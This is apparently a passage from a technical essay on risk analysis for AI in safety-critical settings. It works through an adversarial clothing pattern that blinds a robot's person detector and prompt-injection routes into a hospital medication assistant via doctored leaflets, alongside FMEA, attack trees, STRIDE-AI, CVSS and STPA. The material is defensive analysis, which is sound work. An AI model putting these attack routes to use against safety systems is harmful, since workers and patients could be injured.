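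ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It sorts AI technologies into those that engineers can assess with existing functional safety standards, those that they can assess with additional methods, and those for which there are no adequate methods yet. The risk factors it discusses include malicious inputs.

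A conventional guard is the most useful of these options against the jacket. The maker could add a laser scanner that stops the arm whenever a person or object crosses the gap, regardless of clothing. But the scanner would also stop the arm for a dropped glove, and the factory may have bought a learned detector to avoid such stops.

TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements, as the testing company Nemko points out. ISO/IEC plans to set requirements in the first part of a successor, TS 22440. The third part contains worked examples, and the comment period on a draft of it closed in April 2026.

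### Guide words, fault trees and FMEA

Three older methods help engineers find what could go wrong in the cell. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each intended function. For the detector, "no" could mean that it reports nobody when a person is there, "late" that it reports the person after the arm has reached them, and "other than" that it mistakes the person for a trolley. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each failure.

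The guide words cover deliberate causes as well as accidental ones, so the team can list "patterned jacket" beside "dirty lens". The method suits the detector because the detector has few possible outputs. For a language model, "other than the intended answer" covers almost every possible text, so the guide word gives the team little help.

Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The arm can strike a worker if the detector misses him and the scanner also fails. If each device fails independently in 1 of every 1,000 entries, both fail in 1 of every million. Engineers add such backups so that no single failure can cause a hazard, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a basic aim of the design. The jacket makes the detector certain to fail, which raises the rate at which both fail to 1 in 1,000. The scanner still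 gives protection unless the attacker can defeat both devices through a shared weakness.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from each component's failure modes up to their effects on the system. In traditional FMEA, the team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detection ($D$), and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number (RPN). A high detection score means that existing checks are unlikely to catch the problem in time.

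For the cell, one line might read: "Detector reports no person when one is in the gap; cause, a rare mix of clothing, posture and light; effect, arm strikes worker." The injury could be fatal, so the team gives severity a 9. The cause is rare and gets a 2. Daily checks have a fair chance of revealing the weakness, so detection gets a 4:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D = 9 \times 2 \times 4 = 72$$

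If an attacker can produce the rare input at will, the occurrence score rises to 10 and the risk priority number rises to 360. A team that deals with the highest numbers first would then move this line far up its list, even though the detector and the injury haven't changed. The detection score may also be too low, because an attacker can keep the jacket out of sight during the daily checks. A detection score of 10 would bring the risk priority number to 900.

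| Cause of the missed person | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Attacker who can produce the input | 9 | 10 | 4 | 360 |
| The same attacker, avoiding the checks | 9 | 10 | 10 | 900 |

An occurrence score of 10 assumes that an attacker exists and wants to act. Most factories have no such attacker, and a team that gave every possible attack a 10 would have a list full of emergencies. But if the team keeps the score of 2, it assumes that chance limits how often the event happens, even though a person can choose to cause it. Listing accidents and attacks on separate lines would help, as it does in a medical device file, but the team would still be multiplying a guessed attack score as if it were like any other.

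The scores are rankings, so 360 doesn't mean five times as much risk as 72. A minor injury with severity 2, occurrence 9 and detection 4 also gets 72. In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with tables that give severity more weight. This helps with attacks because, of the three scores, severity depends least on the attacker's plans.

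The same row can also lead to different remedies for chance failures and for those an attacker causes. Retraining the detector on unusual clothing makes chance failures less common, but it may remove only one of the patterns an attacker could use. The laser scanner works against both kinds of failure.

### Adding attackers to the table

In 2014, Christoph Schmittner and colleagues published an extension of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) called failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). It keeps the FMEA table and adds threat modes, the ways in which someone could make a component misbehave. Each threat requires a vulnerability and a person or group able to exploit it. Analysts estimate its likelihood from the attacker's motivation and abilities, how easily the attacker can reach the system, and how unusual the system is. Carmakers use a related idea when they rate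 the feasibility of attacks on vehicles.

In the robot cell, the component would be the camera with its detector, the vulnerability a sensitivity to certain patterns, and the attacker perhaps a dismissed employee. The arm still strikes a worker, so the dirty lens and the jacket appear in one table with the same injury. This solves part of the handover problem in medical devices, where a security finding can lose its meaning when it is transferred to the safety file. The team also has to identify who can reach the camera's view, namely anyone who can influence what workers wear. A security team concerned with passwords might overlook this group.

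The motivation score remains a judgement, and it can change overnight if the factory announces redundancies. Rows that each list a single cause are also poorly suited to attacks carried out in stages. An attacker might steal a password, log in to the controller, switch off the scanner and then hand over the jacket. Each step could look minor in its own row, so the team needs a tree to see how the steps combine.

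Filling in the rows also depends on knowing the vulnerability. For the detector, the team may only be able to write "unknown patterns". That is as vague as "hostile text of unknown form" was for the medication assistant, though it is a good argument for the scanner.

### Hazards without a fault

The jacket exposes another gap in these methods, because nothing in the cell breaks and the detector runs exactly as built. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers used to assume implicitly that a system was safe if it worked as intended. Engineers had to examine that assumption because of autonomous machines, and did so most explicitly in the car industry.

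ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicle hazards that arise from the limits of a function or from reasonably foreseeable misuse by people. For example, a camera with no fault may still fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make known hazardous scenarios safer by improving the function or restricting where it operates. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and long test drives, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

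The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats, so applying it to attackers extends it beyond its stated scope. The extension has some appeal because an unknown pattern that hides a worker closely resembles an unknown hazardous scenario. However, reducing the number of unknown scenarios through testing protects much less against an attacker searching for those that remain than against chance encounters with them.

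Suppose the detector has $m$ unknown triggers, and trigger $i$ turns up by chance in a fraction $p_i$ of entries. The maker tests $n$ random entries and fixes every trigger it meets, without creating new ones. If triggers never turn up together, the expected rate of accidental misses after the tests is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

while the expected number of triggers left for an attacker is

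$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_i)^n$$

Suppose there are 10 common triggers, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 rare ones, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. After 100,000 test entries, the maker has almost certainly found all the common triggers and about one of the rare ones. Fixing these cuts the rate of accidental misses by 99%, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. But the number of triggers falls by only about 1%, from 1,010 to 999, and an attacker needs only one of them.

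The maker can also search for working patterns, using the same kind of program an attacker would use and direct access to the model, which an outsider may lack. This is a much better test than more ordinary entries, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If a skilled team finds no working pattern in three weeks, a better team or a new search method might still find one.

The design measures in ISO 21448 work better against deliberate misuse than its random testing does. If the maker adds a sensor that doesn't rely on appearance, or limits the arm to a speed at which it can't seriously injure anyone, the maker no longer has to find every pattern an attacker could use. A slower arm moves fewer doors an hour, so some factories will refuse the speed limit.

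### TRITON and separate domains

In 2017, attackers entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the workstation used to program its Triconex safety controllers, which shut the process down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers installed malware, later called TRITON, that could rewrite the controllers' programs. Many safety engineers used to treat a plant's safety controllers as the last line of defence, separate from the systems that attackers were likely to reach.

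The security company FireEye, which disclosed the attack that December, reported that some controllers went into a safe state and shut down the process after a check found that the program code in their redundant processors didn't match. FireEye concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

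The controllers were certified for use up to SIL 3, and the attack didn't make that certification wrong, because the failure rates behind it concerned faulty hardware and no hardware had failed. Each controller has three processors that vote, so two good ones can overrule a broken one. If an attacker loads the same malicious program into all three, they will agree. The consistency check exposed this attack only because the attackers made a mistake, and the plant's owner couldn't count on that happening again.

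After the TRITON attack, a safety assessment that excluded the security of the safety controllers themselves was hard to defend. Those controllers were conventional, and the attackers had to get into the plant's network to reprogram them. An attacker can also influence a learned detector through its camera input, without logging in to any system.

### Rating protection by the attacker

Under IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the network connections between zones. They then set a target security level for each zone based on the attackers it should withstand.

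Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by people with simple means, general skills, few resources and little motivation. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and specific knowledge of industrial control systems. Level 4 protects against attackers who have such knowledge, extensive resources and high motivation.

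Security levels make the problem manageable without a list of attacks or an estimate of their frequency. In the min-max problem described earlier, the defender faces the worst situation in $A$, the set of situations an opponent can bring about. A security level narrows $A$ to the situations a particular class of attacker could bring about. The plant's owner then doesn't have to prepare for every imaginable opponent and can see which ones it has chosen to leave out.

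Both scales run from 1 to 4, and it is easy to assume that security level 2 corresponds to SIL 2. To convert one into the other, an engineer would need the hourly rate of dangerous failures caused by attacks:

$$h = \sum_k a_k s_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the number of attempts per hour by attackers of class $k$, and $s_k$ is the chance that an attempt causes a dangerous failure. A security level implies that $s_k$ is low for the classes it covers, but it does not give a value for $s_k$ or any information about $a_k$. If two plants have identical protection at level 2, but one attracts an attempt every decade and the other attracts one every week, the rate of dangerous failures could be hundreds of times higher at the second plant.

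Protection can also weaken over time, as it can in medical devices, when published tools let less skilled people carry out specialist attacks. The patterned jacket is an extreme case because wearing it takes no skill, even if designing the pattern takes an expert. The requirements in IEC 62443 mostly cover things such as user accounts, software integrity and data flows, rather than what passes in front of a camera.

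So engineers have to keep the two ratings separate and coordinate the work behind them. IEC refers readers of its draft third edition of IEC 61508 to a technical report on this, IEC TR 63069. *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, by Pereira, Hirata and colleagues, gives the example of a bank's revolving door. For safety, a guard must be able to unlock the door in an emergency so that people can escape, but for security it must never unlock in an emergency, because an armed person could get in. A SIL and a security level wouldn't reveal this conflict. Pereira and colleagues propose splitting the door into two lanes, with the entry blocked and the exit controlled.

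### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) will require machine makers to consider attackers. Machines lawfully placed on the market before that date can stay on sale.

The new European Union rules require control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Makers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. These duties fit TRITON closely, but the jacket leaves the software and data untouched, so there is no intervention to record. If the law covers the jacket, it does so through the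 clause on malicious attempts.

In January 2026, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the rules on corruption, and a related rule on keeping logs, until 11 December 2027. Their request did not include the clause on malicious attempts. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the requirements are unclear and that the supporting technical standards will arrive too late. The European trade union confederation ETUC had already objected to a delay, arguing that firms that had not yet prepared would not do so with more time, and that buyers would struggle to tell protected machines from unprotected ones. In August 2026, *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, still gave 20 January 2027 as the regulation's start date.

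Safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must also always be assessed by an independent body. This would clearly include a detector that keeps learning in the factory, though a maker might argue that a detector whose training has ended does not evolve. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 also changed the rules for machinery. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects safety include a vision system that detects humans, much like the one in the robot cell.

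The regulation doesn't define how skilled or well funded a reasonably foreseeable attacker is. A maker could use an attacker class from IEC 62443, but it would still have to decide whether such an attacker might try to fool the camera. Researchers have published printed patterns that hide people from detectors, so a maker can hardly call the general method unforeseeable. It could still argue that the particular pattern was unforeseeable, but less convincingly if a simple scanner would have stopped the arm anyway.

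## Starting from the attacker

Many security engineers think the analysis should start by asking who wants to do harm, what those people would gain and what they can reach, and that the safety standards are wrong to start elsewhere. These engineers see deliberate misuse as a security problem, because nobody can work out an opponent's choices by examining a machine's parts.

Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, gave an early statement of this view for learned systems. They criticised people in machine learning for reducing risk almost exclusively by building more robust models. They wanted organisations to consider an attacker's motivation (such as money, revenge or fame), goal, skill and equipment, since technical resources range from few for a hobbyist to nearly unlimited for a state-backed group. Because new kinds of attack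 are hard to predict, they also wanted organisations to have ways of limiting the damage that work even when the model fails to resist an attack.

Attackers' goals have changed too. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, explain that intruders traditionally tried to gain access to a computer system, raise their privileges and steal data. With an AI system, they may want to change its outputs, slow it down or flood its operators with false alarms. Smith and Ingram add that an attacker who can get into the surrounding computers often finds an ordinary break-in more practical than a mathematical attack on the model. In early 2024, for example, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some model files can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads them, and a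 developer who only tested the model's answers would not notice.

Some security researchers start from the system rather than the attacker. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) warned against chasing each newly publicised attack. They divided a generic learning system into nine components and listed 78 risks. Their top ten includes both attacks, such as tampering with training data, and design flaws, such as a model that memorises its training data, because attackers can exploit design flaws too. Analysts now usually combine the two approaches, describing the system first and then the people who might attack it.

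### Building a threat model

The usual method is threat modelling, which the FDA also expects of device makers. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies it to a healthcare assistant much like the medication assistant. Their healthcare assistant has a web application, a store of patient records, a language model, outside resources such as translators and medical databases, and an orchestrator, a program that plans tasks and passes information between the other parts.

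The hospital's team would start with assets, the things an attacker might want to steal, change or disable. These include patient records, the doses in the reference library, the draft orders and the assistant's ability to run. The team would then look at entry points, the places where an outsider can put something into the system, such as patient messages, copied drug leaflets, clinicians' logins and software updates.

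The team then draws trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system that have different privileges. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight, including boundaries for users, outside resources and model management. They treated every data flow across a boundary as a possible attack route and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. This assumption saves a lot of work, but it leaves out a pharmacist who edits the library from inside, unless the team adds him separately.

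The team then sets out the attackers' goals and resources. The goals in the healthcare study were to interfere with medical procedures, leak records and disrupt access to them. The hospital might consider three attackers with different resources: a patient with an ordinary account, an outsider who controls a website and a member of staff. The team can then trace routes from an entry point to a goal. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each route into preconditions, execution and final impact. For the doctored leaflet, the precondition is that the hospital copies outside text without checking it, the execution is the attacker's edit, and the impact is an overdose.

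In the last step, treatment, the team can remove an entry point, block a route, make the route harder to follow, or accept it. This resembles risk control in the safety standards, but the team chooses controls by their effect on a route rather than on a single hazard.

### STRIDE and its adaptation to machine learning

A team that simply asks "what could an attacker do here?" will get uneven answers. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft, gives them six threats to consider for every component and data flow. The name is made from their initials:

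| Threat | Example for the medication assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone logs in as a clinician |
| Tampering | Someone changes a dose in the library |
| Repudiation | A clinician denies signing an order, and no record proves it |
| Information disclosure | One patient sees another's records |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the assistant with messages until it stops |
| Elevation of privilege | A patient gains a clinician's powers |

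Each threat violates a property the system should have. Tampering violates integrity, for instance, and information disclosure violates confidentiality. These properties are fairly clear for conventional software but need new definitions for a learned system. A hospital can secure its training data and still leak it, because a model trained on that data may reproduce parts of it.

STRIDE-AI supplies such definitions. For example, it treats a training set as confidential if an observer of the finished model learns no more about any entry than they would if a random entry had replaced it. The method starts from failure mode and effects analysis. For each asset, such as a dataset or a trained model, the team lists the asset's functions and asks how each could fail or be abused. The team then matches each failure mode to the property it violates, and through that property to a STRIDE threat.

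One worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants sign their readings, so the analysts could rule out an attacker who adds false readings. But the company later adds the labels that the model learns from, and the signatures don't stop someone from swapping those labels. A team that had only asked whether the data was signed would have missed this attack.

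STRIDE-AI therefore makes good use of a safety method, though it depends on the same knowledge of failure modes. Its developers accept that nobody can list every failure mode at the first attempt, so they want teams to keep updating the list. They ranked the threats in the solar example with DREAD, in which analysts score each threat on factors such as damage and ease of exploitation. Security specialists no longer recommend relying on DREAD alone, because different people score the same threat differently.

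Teams can also consult catalogues of known attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains one called ATLAS, which it organises by tactics and techniques. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at some stage of an attack, such as gaining access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS includes case studies of real incidents and of demonstrations by security researchers.

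The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it revised in March 2025. For models that classify or predict, NIST covers evasion (inputs that cause errors), poisoning (corrupted training data or models) and attacks on privacy. For generative models, it adds attacks through the supply chain, through a user's own prompts and through text planted in outside documents. Catalogues like this help a team remember known classes of attack, but they don't show which attacks someone could combine against a particular hospital or how much work that would take.

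### Attack trees

An attack tree shows the combinations of steps that could achieve an attacker's goal. Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, popularised the method in 1999. The goal is the root of the tree, and the branches below it divide the goal into steps. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but all of them at an AND node.

Suppose an attacker wants the medication assistant to draft an overdose. One route runs through a leaflet. The attacker has to take control of a website that the hospital copies from, which takes 5 days of effort, and then write text that the model will follow, which takes 1 day. The other route uses a clinician's stolen password and takes 2 days in all. If $C$ is the attacker's cost, the rules are

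$$C(\text{OR}) = \min_i C_i \qquad C(\text{AND}) = \sum_i C_i$$

so the cheapest attack costs $\min(5 + 1,\; 2) = 2$ days. The hospital can now compare defences:

| Defence | Leaflet route | Password route | Attacker's minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Stop copying outside leaflets | Blocked | 2 days | 2 days |
| Require a physical key for clinicians' logins | 6 days | Blocked | 6 days |

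Blocking the password route triples the attacker's minimum cost, while blocking only the leaflet route does not raise it for an attacker who knows both. The hospital reaches this result without estimating how likely an attack is. It also accounts for the attacker switching routes, which an ordinary safety file entry does not.

For learned systems, the tree also shows how much of a route's protection comes from the model. If someone publishes a wording that the model reliably follows, writing the text takes minutes instead of a day. The website step still takes 5 days, so the leaflet route falls only from 6 days to about 5. Most of the protection on that route comes from the website's ordinary security, and very little comes from the model's resistance.

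Security engineers use attack-defence trees to represent weaknesses in defences. These trees add the defender's measures as nodes, and each measure can have an attack against it. For example, an attacker with a stolen password might trick the hospital's help desk into issuing a new physical key. If that takes another 3 days, the password route takes $2 + 3 = 5$ days, and the attacker's minimum is 5 days instead of 6.

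The accuracy of all these figures depends on how complete the list of routes is. Just as a missing event makes the total in the risk sum look too low, a missing route in a tree can only make the attacker's minimum effort look too high. If the hospital has overlooked a route that takes half a day, an attacker needs at most half a day, however carefully the team estimated the other routes. The hospital also has to decide which attackers it wants to withstand, as plant owners do when they choose a security level under IEC 62443.

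### Scoring effort

Few teams can estimate an attacker's effort in days, so most use scales. Carmakers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, which uses a rating of attack feasibility instead of likelihood. In one of its methods, engineers consider the time, expertise, knowledge of the product and equipment an attack requires, and how easily the attacker can get access to the product. An attack that demands more of the attacker gets a lower feasibility rating. Engineers then combine the rating with the severity of the impact to get a risk value.

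These factors distinguish well between attacks on cars, since one may require a specialist with custom equipment inside the vehicle and another only a phone. They are less useful for comparing attacks on a language model. Any patient can write to the medication assistant from home at any hour, so access and equipment hardly limit anyone. The remaining factors are time, expertise and knowledge, and an attacker needs far less of all three once someone publishes a method that works.

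Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare study uses the word "likelihood", but the scores mostly describe effort. They rate each route from 1 to 5 according to how much an attacker must know about the hospital's procedures and how technically difficult the attack is. They rate impact from 1 to 5 as well, and give each harm the likelihood of its most feasible route:

| Harm | Likelihood | Impact | Risk score |
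|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendation | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi give prompt injection a 4 because it requires no clinical knowledge and only a user's access. On their scale, 4 means "likely" and applies where known techniques exist and the system has moderate defences. This definition covers how the attack works but not how many people are trying it. They set the scores themselves and have left checks by doctors and security practitioners to future work. The order of the harms looks sensible, but nobody has yet tested it.

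### Attack-defence trees with borrowed scores

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, a companion study of the same healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) tried to base the scores on outside data. They matched each step in their attack-defence trees to a published vulnerability in other software. Such vulnerabilities usually have ratings under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide what to fix first. Where they found no match for a new kind of attack, they adapted the rating of a similar vulnerability.

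The part of a CVSS rating that measures ease of attack is

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

where $AV$ depends on how close the attacker must get, $AC$ on how complex the attack is, $PR$ on what privileges it needs and $UI$ on whether some other person has to do something, such as click a link. An easy attack over a network that needs no privileges and no help gets $8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$, the highest possible value.

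At an OR node they take the highest score, since an attacker will choose the easiest option. At an AND node they take the lowest, the score of the hardest step. A route with five hard steps therefore scores the same as a route with one, whereas in the tree that measured days of effort, each extra step added to the total.

Nagaraja and Bahsi add impact only at the root. They assign every goal one serious loss, of integrity, confidentiality or availability, and each is worth 3.60 points, so a manipulated treatment, a leaked record and a system outage have the same impact. Of the 15 branches they scored, 13 got 7.5 out of 10. They acknowledge this clustering and explain that most of these attacks are easy to carry out over a network. They also say that equal scores don't mean equal risks, and that the scores are more useful for comparing defences.

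For prompt injection, they listed five ways to gain control of what reaches the model, including a stolen account, a hijacked device and a malicious user. They then compared four sets of defences:

| Defences | Ease of attack | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Make all five ways in harder | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Add guardrails around the model only | 2.22 | 5.9 |
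| Make all five ways in harder and require human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The comparison shows why protecting one way in has a limited effect when four others remain. But human approval, the most expensive measure they considered, does not change the score once the hospital has made all five ways in harder to use. Their method represents approval through the $UI$ factor, so a clinician who reviews a prescription counts the same as a victim who has to click a link. The medication assistant's safety depends mostly on how carefully clinicians read the drafts, which the score does not measure.

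Another rule can make the defences look better than they are. If most of the ways in are complex, Nagaraja and Bahsi also count the injection as complex. If the hospital protects accounts and devices but does nothing about malicious users, three of the five ways in become complex, and the score for the whole route falls to 2.22. But a malicious user who already has an account faces no new obstacle, and without this rule his route would score 2.84.

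The score falls from 3.89 to 1.62 because of the researchers' assumptions about the defences, for instance that cleaning up the text of a prompt raises the complexity of an attack from low to high. The researchers report no attacks on a working system before and after the defences were added, and no outside review of the ratings. A hospital would have to test the assumptions on its own assistant.

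### FRAME and the problem of validation

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) went further in automation and validation. It is for people who know their own system but are not experts in attacks on machine learning. The system's owner chooses one type of attacker and answers a questionnaire about what that attacker can reach, how much the model reveals and how serious various losses would be. FRAME then ranks a fixed list of attacks.

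For each attack, the program multiplies the scores for the conditions that the attack requires, so a single impossible condition normally removes it from the ranking. It rescales the result and multiplies it by a success rate, which comes from published experiments on similar systems. The program does this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a printed pattern in front of a camera. If the two results are $L_d$ and $L_p$, the likelihood that the attack succeeds is

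$$L = 1 - (1 - L_d)(1 - L_p)$$

and the risk score is $L$ times the impact, on a scale from 0 to 10. The impact formula appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it gives a lower impact when the owner reports more severe losses, although Shapira and colleagues state that impact should rise.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that organisations were already using. One ranks product reviews on a shopping site, and the attacker is someone who poses as a buyer. The top risk (score 5.98) was that the attacker would submit many versions of a review and learn from their positions what the model favours. When they added a defence that retrains the model on such attacks, they lowered their figure for the attack's success rate to 30%, based on published results, and the score fell to 1.80.

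Developers and researchers who worked on the six systems agreed with the rankings. Three experts on attacks against machine learning rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the experts discussed each case and answered together, after seeing FRAME's rankings. People often find a plausible list convincing, so a stricter test would have asked the experts to rank the attacks themselves first.

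The success rates also have weaknesses. A language model extracted them from research papers, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, so FRAME has less evidence about systems that read text. The papers also describe attacks that someone thought worth publishing, under conditions the researchers chose. The rates estimate whether an attempt will work but, like the other scores, don't measure how often anyone will try.

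Researchers have had few real attacks to check these rankings against. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a review for the UK government, found 72 risk assessments related to AI but collected only 23 case studies of attacks, some of which were theoretical demonstrations. The reviewers listed the shortage of real cases as a limitation.

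### Authorised users of an intact system

The main objection to starting from the attacker is that these methods protect the system, while misuse may harm someone else. A team could check for all six STRIDE threats and still miss the man who invented a sleep disorder to get a sedative. He logs in under his own name, changes no data and doesn't deny sending his message. He sees nobody else's records, the assistant keeps running, and he never has more than a patient's privileges.

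Trust boundaries don't help much either. The man's message crosses the boundary around users, so the team would examine that flow, but they would be looking for hostile content, and his message has none. CVSS would give the message a score of zero because it causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers some misuse by users. For generative models, it includes "misuse enablement" as an attacker's objective, which means getting around restrictions the owner has placed on the model's use. This covers jailbreaks, but not the man with the invented disorder, because he encountered no restriction.

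Defenders of attack trees reply that the analyst can choose any root. The method doesn't require the goal to be damage to the system, so the hospital can write "someone is drugged with a prescribed sedative" at the top and work downwards. One of Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees comes close to this, with "intervene in medical procedures" as its root and a malicious user as one of its leaves. However, their malicious user writes prompts that manipulate the model, and they still score the result as a loss of integrity.

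The reply is a good one, and the new root also shows the limit of what restricting the assistant can achieve, which an analysis of the assistant alone would miss. Suppose the man needs half a day to get the sedative through the assistant and 2 days to get it by lying to a doctor in person. If the assistant stops drafting orders for sedatives, the minimum time he needs rises from half a day to 2 days, and no further restriction on the assistant can raise it above that. A pharmacy check on how many sedatives a patient has recently received would make both routes harder, and it would inconvenience fewer honest patients than having the assistant refuse all sedative orders.

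But the hospital's security team would need help from pharmacists, doctors and perhaps the police to draw such a tree, because much of the route lies outside the computer system. A hospital can manage this for a few dangerous drugs, whereas the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would need a tree for every serious harm that a user might want to cause. Many of the steps in each tree would also take place where the developer can neither see nor block them.

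## Treating safety and security as one control problem

Attack trees begin with a person who wants to cause harm, while safety files mostly begin with something that could go wrong by itself. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues think losses come from inadequate control, so analysts should first identify the states a system must never enter and only then ask whether accident or malice could bring them about.

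Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, applied this idea to computer attacks. They focus on the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state, which the attacker then exploited, whereas security analysts tend to treat the attacker as the cause of a loss. They do this partly because a hospital, for example, can change its own systems but can't do much about who wants to attack it, and may know little about them. Many people could cause a wrong dose in many ways, but all of them lead to the same state, "a patient is taking an unsafe dose." If the hospital can prevent that state, it has some protection even against attackers it doesn't know about.

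Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, proposes one definition covering both safety and security. She argues that people choose their definitions, so the useful question is which one leads to the best solutions. It then matters less whether the man who lied to get a sedative is a safety or a security problem, but the hospital still has to find a way to stop him.

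### Losses without a broken part

Leveson's approach grew out of accidents in which every component worked. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought Washington State's ferries to a standstill. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device had no faults, but the ferries' movement triggered it, and nobody could drive the cars off until enough tow trucks arrived.

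Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a property of how the parts of a system interact. In their model, a controller (a person or a program) sends commands, called control actions, to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the results. It chooses those commands using a process model, its understanding of the thing it controls. If the process model is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command even when it is working correctly.

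Investigators believe the Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software responded to false signals during descent. In their account, sensors in the spacecraft's legs produced the signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines that were slowing the craft, 40 metres above the surface. Someone who deliberately fed false signals to the same software could have caused the same loss.

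### The four steps of STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis based on this model. In the first step, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, a narrower definition than ISO's "potential source of harm". For the medication assistant, one loss is a patient suffering serious bleeding or a blood clot. One hazard is a patient taking too high or too low a dose of a blood thinner, and the worst-case condition might be a bad fall. Analysts then turn the hazard into a constraint, in this case that each patient's dose must stay within the safe range for that patient.

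The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure. The model drafts an order, the clinician authorises it, and the ordering system sends it to the pharmacy. The clinician gets feedback from test results, patients' messages and pharmacists' questions. The model only advises the clinician, but its draft influences what the clinician thinks the patient needs.

In the third step, analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the clinician's action "authorise a blood thinner", the results might be:

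| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The clinician doesn't take it | A patient with a clot never gets the drug |
| The clinician takes it | The clinician authorises ten times the normal dose |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The clinician raises the dose before seeing a blood test that would rule this out |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A repeat order runs for a month after the patient should have stopped |

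The fourth step is to find loss scenarios. These explain why an unsafe action might occur, or how a safe action could go wrong afterwards, as when a clinician authorises 5 mg and the ordering system sends 50 mg.

STPA-Sec, the security version, keeps the same steps and adds deliberate causes to the last one. In the second row of the table, an accidental cause might be the hospital's copying software dropping a decimal point from a drug leaflet, so that 5.0 mg becomes 50. A deliberate cause might be someone editing the leaflet on the outside website. Either way, the model drafts an order for 50 mg, and a clinician who looks up the leaflet finds the same wrong figure, so the feedback confirms the mistake.

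Both causes call for the same constraint. The ordering system must block any dose outside the patient's safe range, and it must take that range from a source that neither the model nor an outside website can change. The separate source helps with accidents as well as attacks. If the hospital copied its limits from the same leaflets, the missing decimal point could make the check fail too. The range has to be specific to the patient because an attacker can pick a dose that looks normal.

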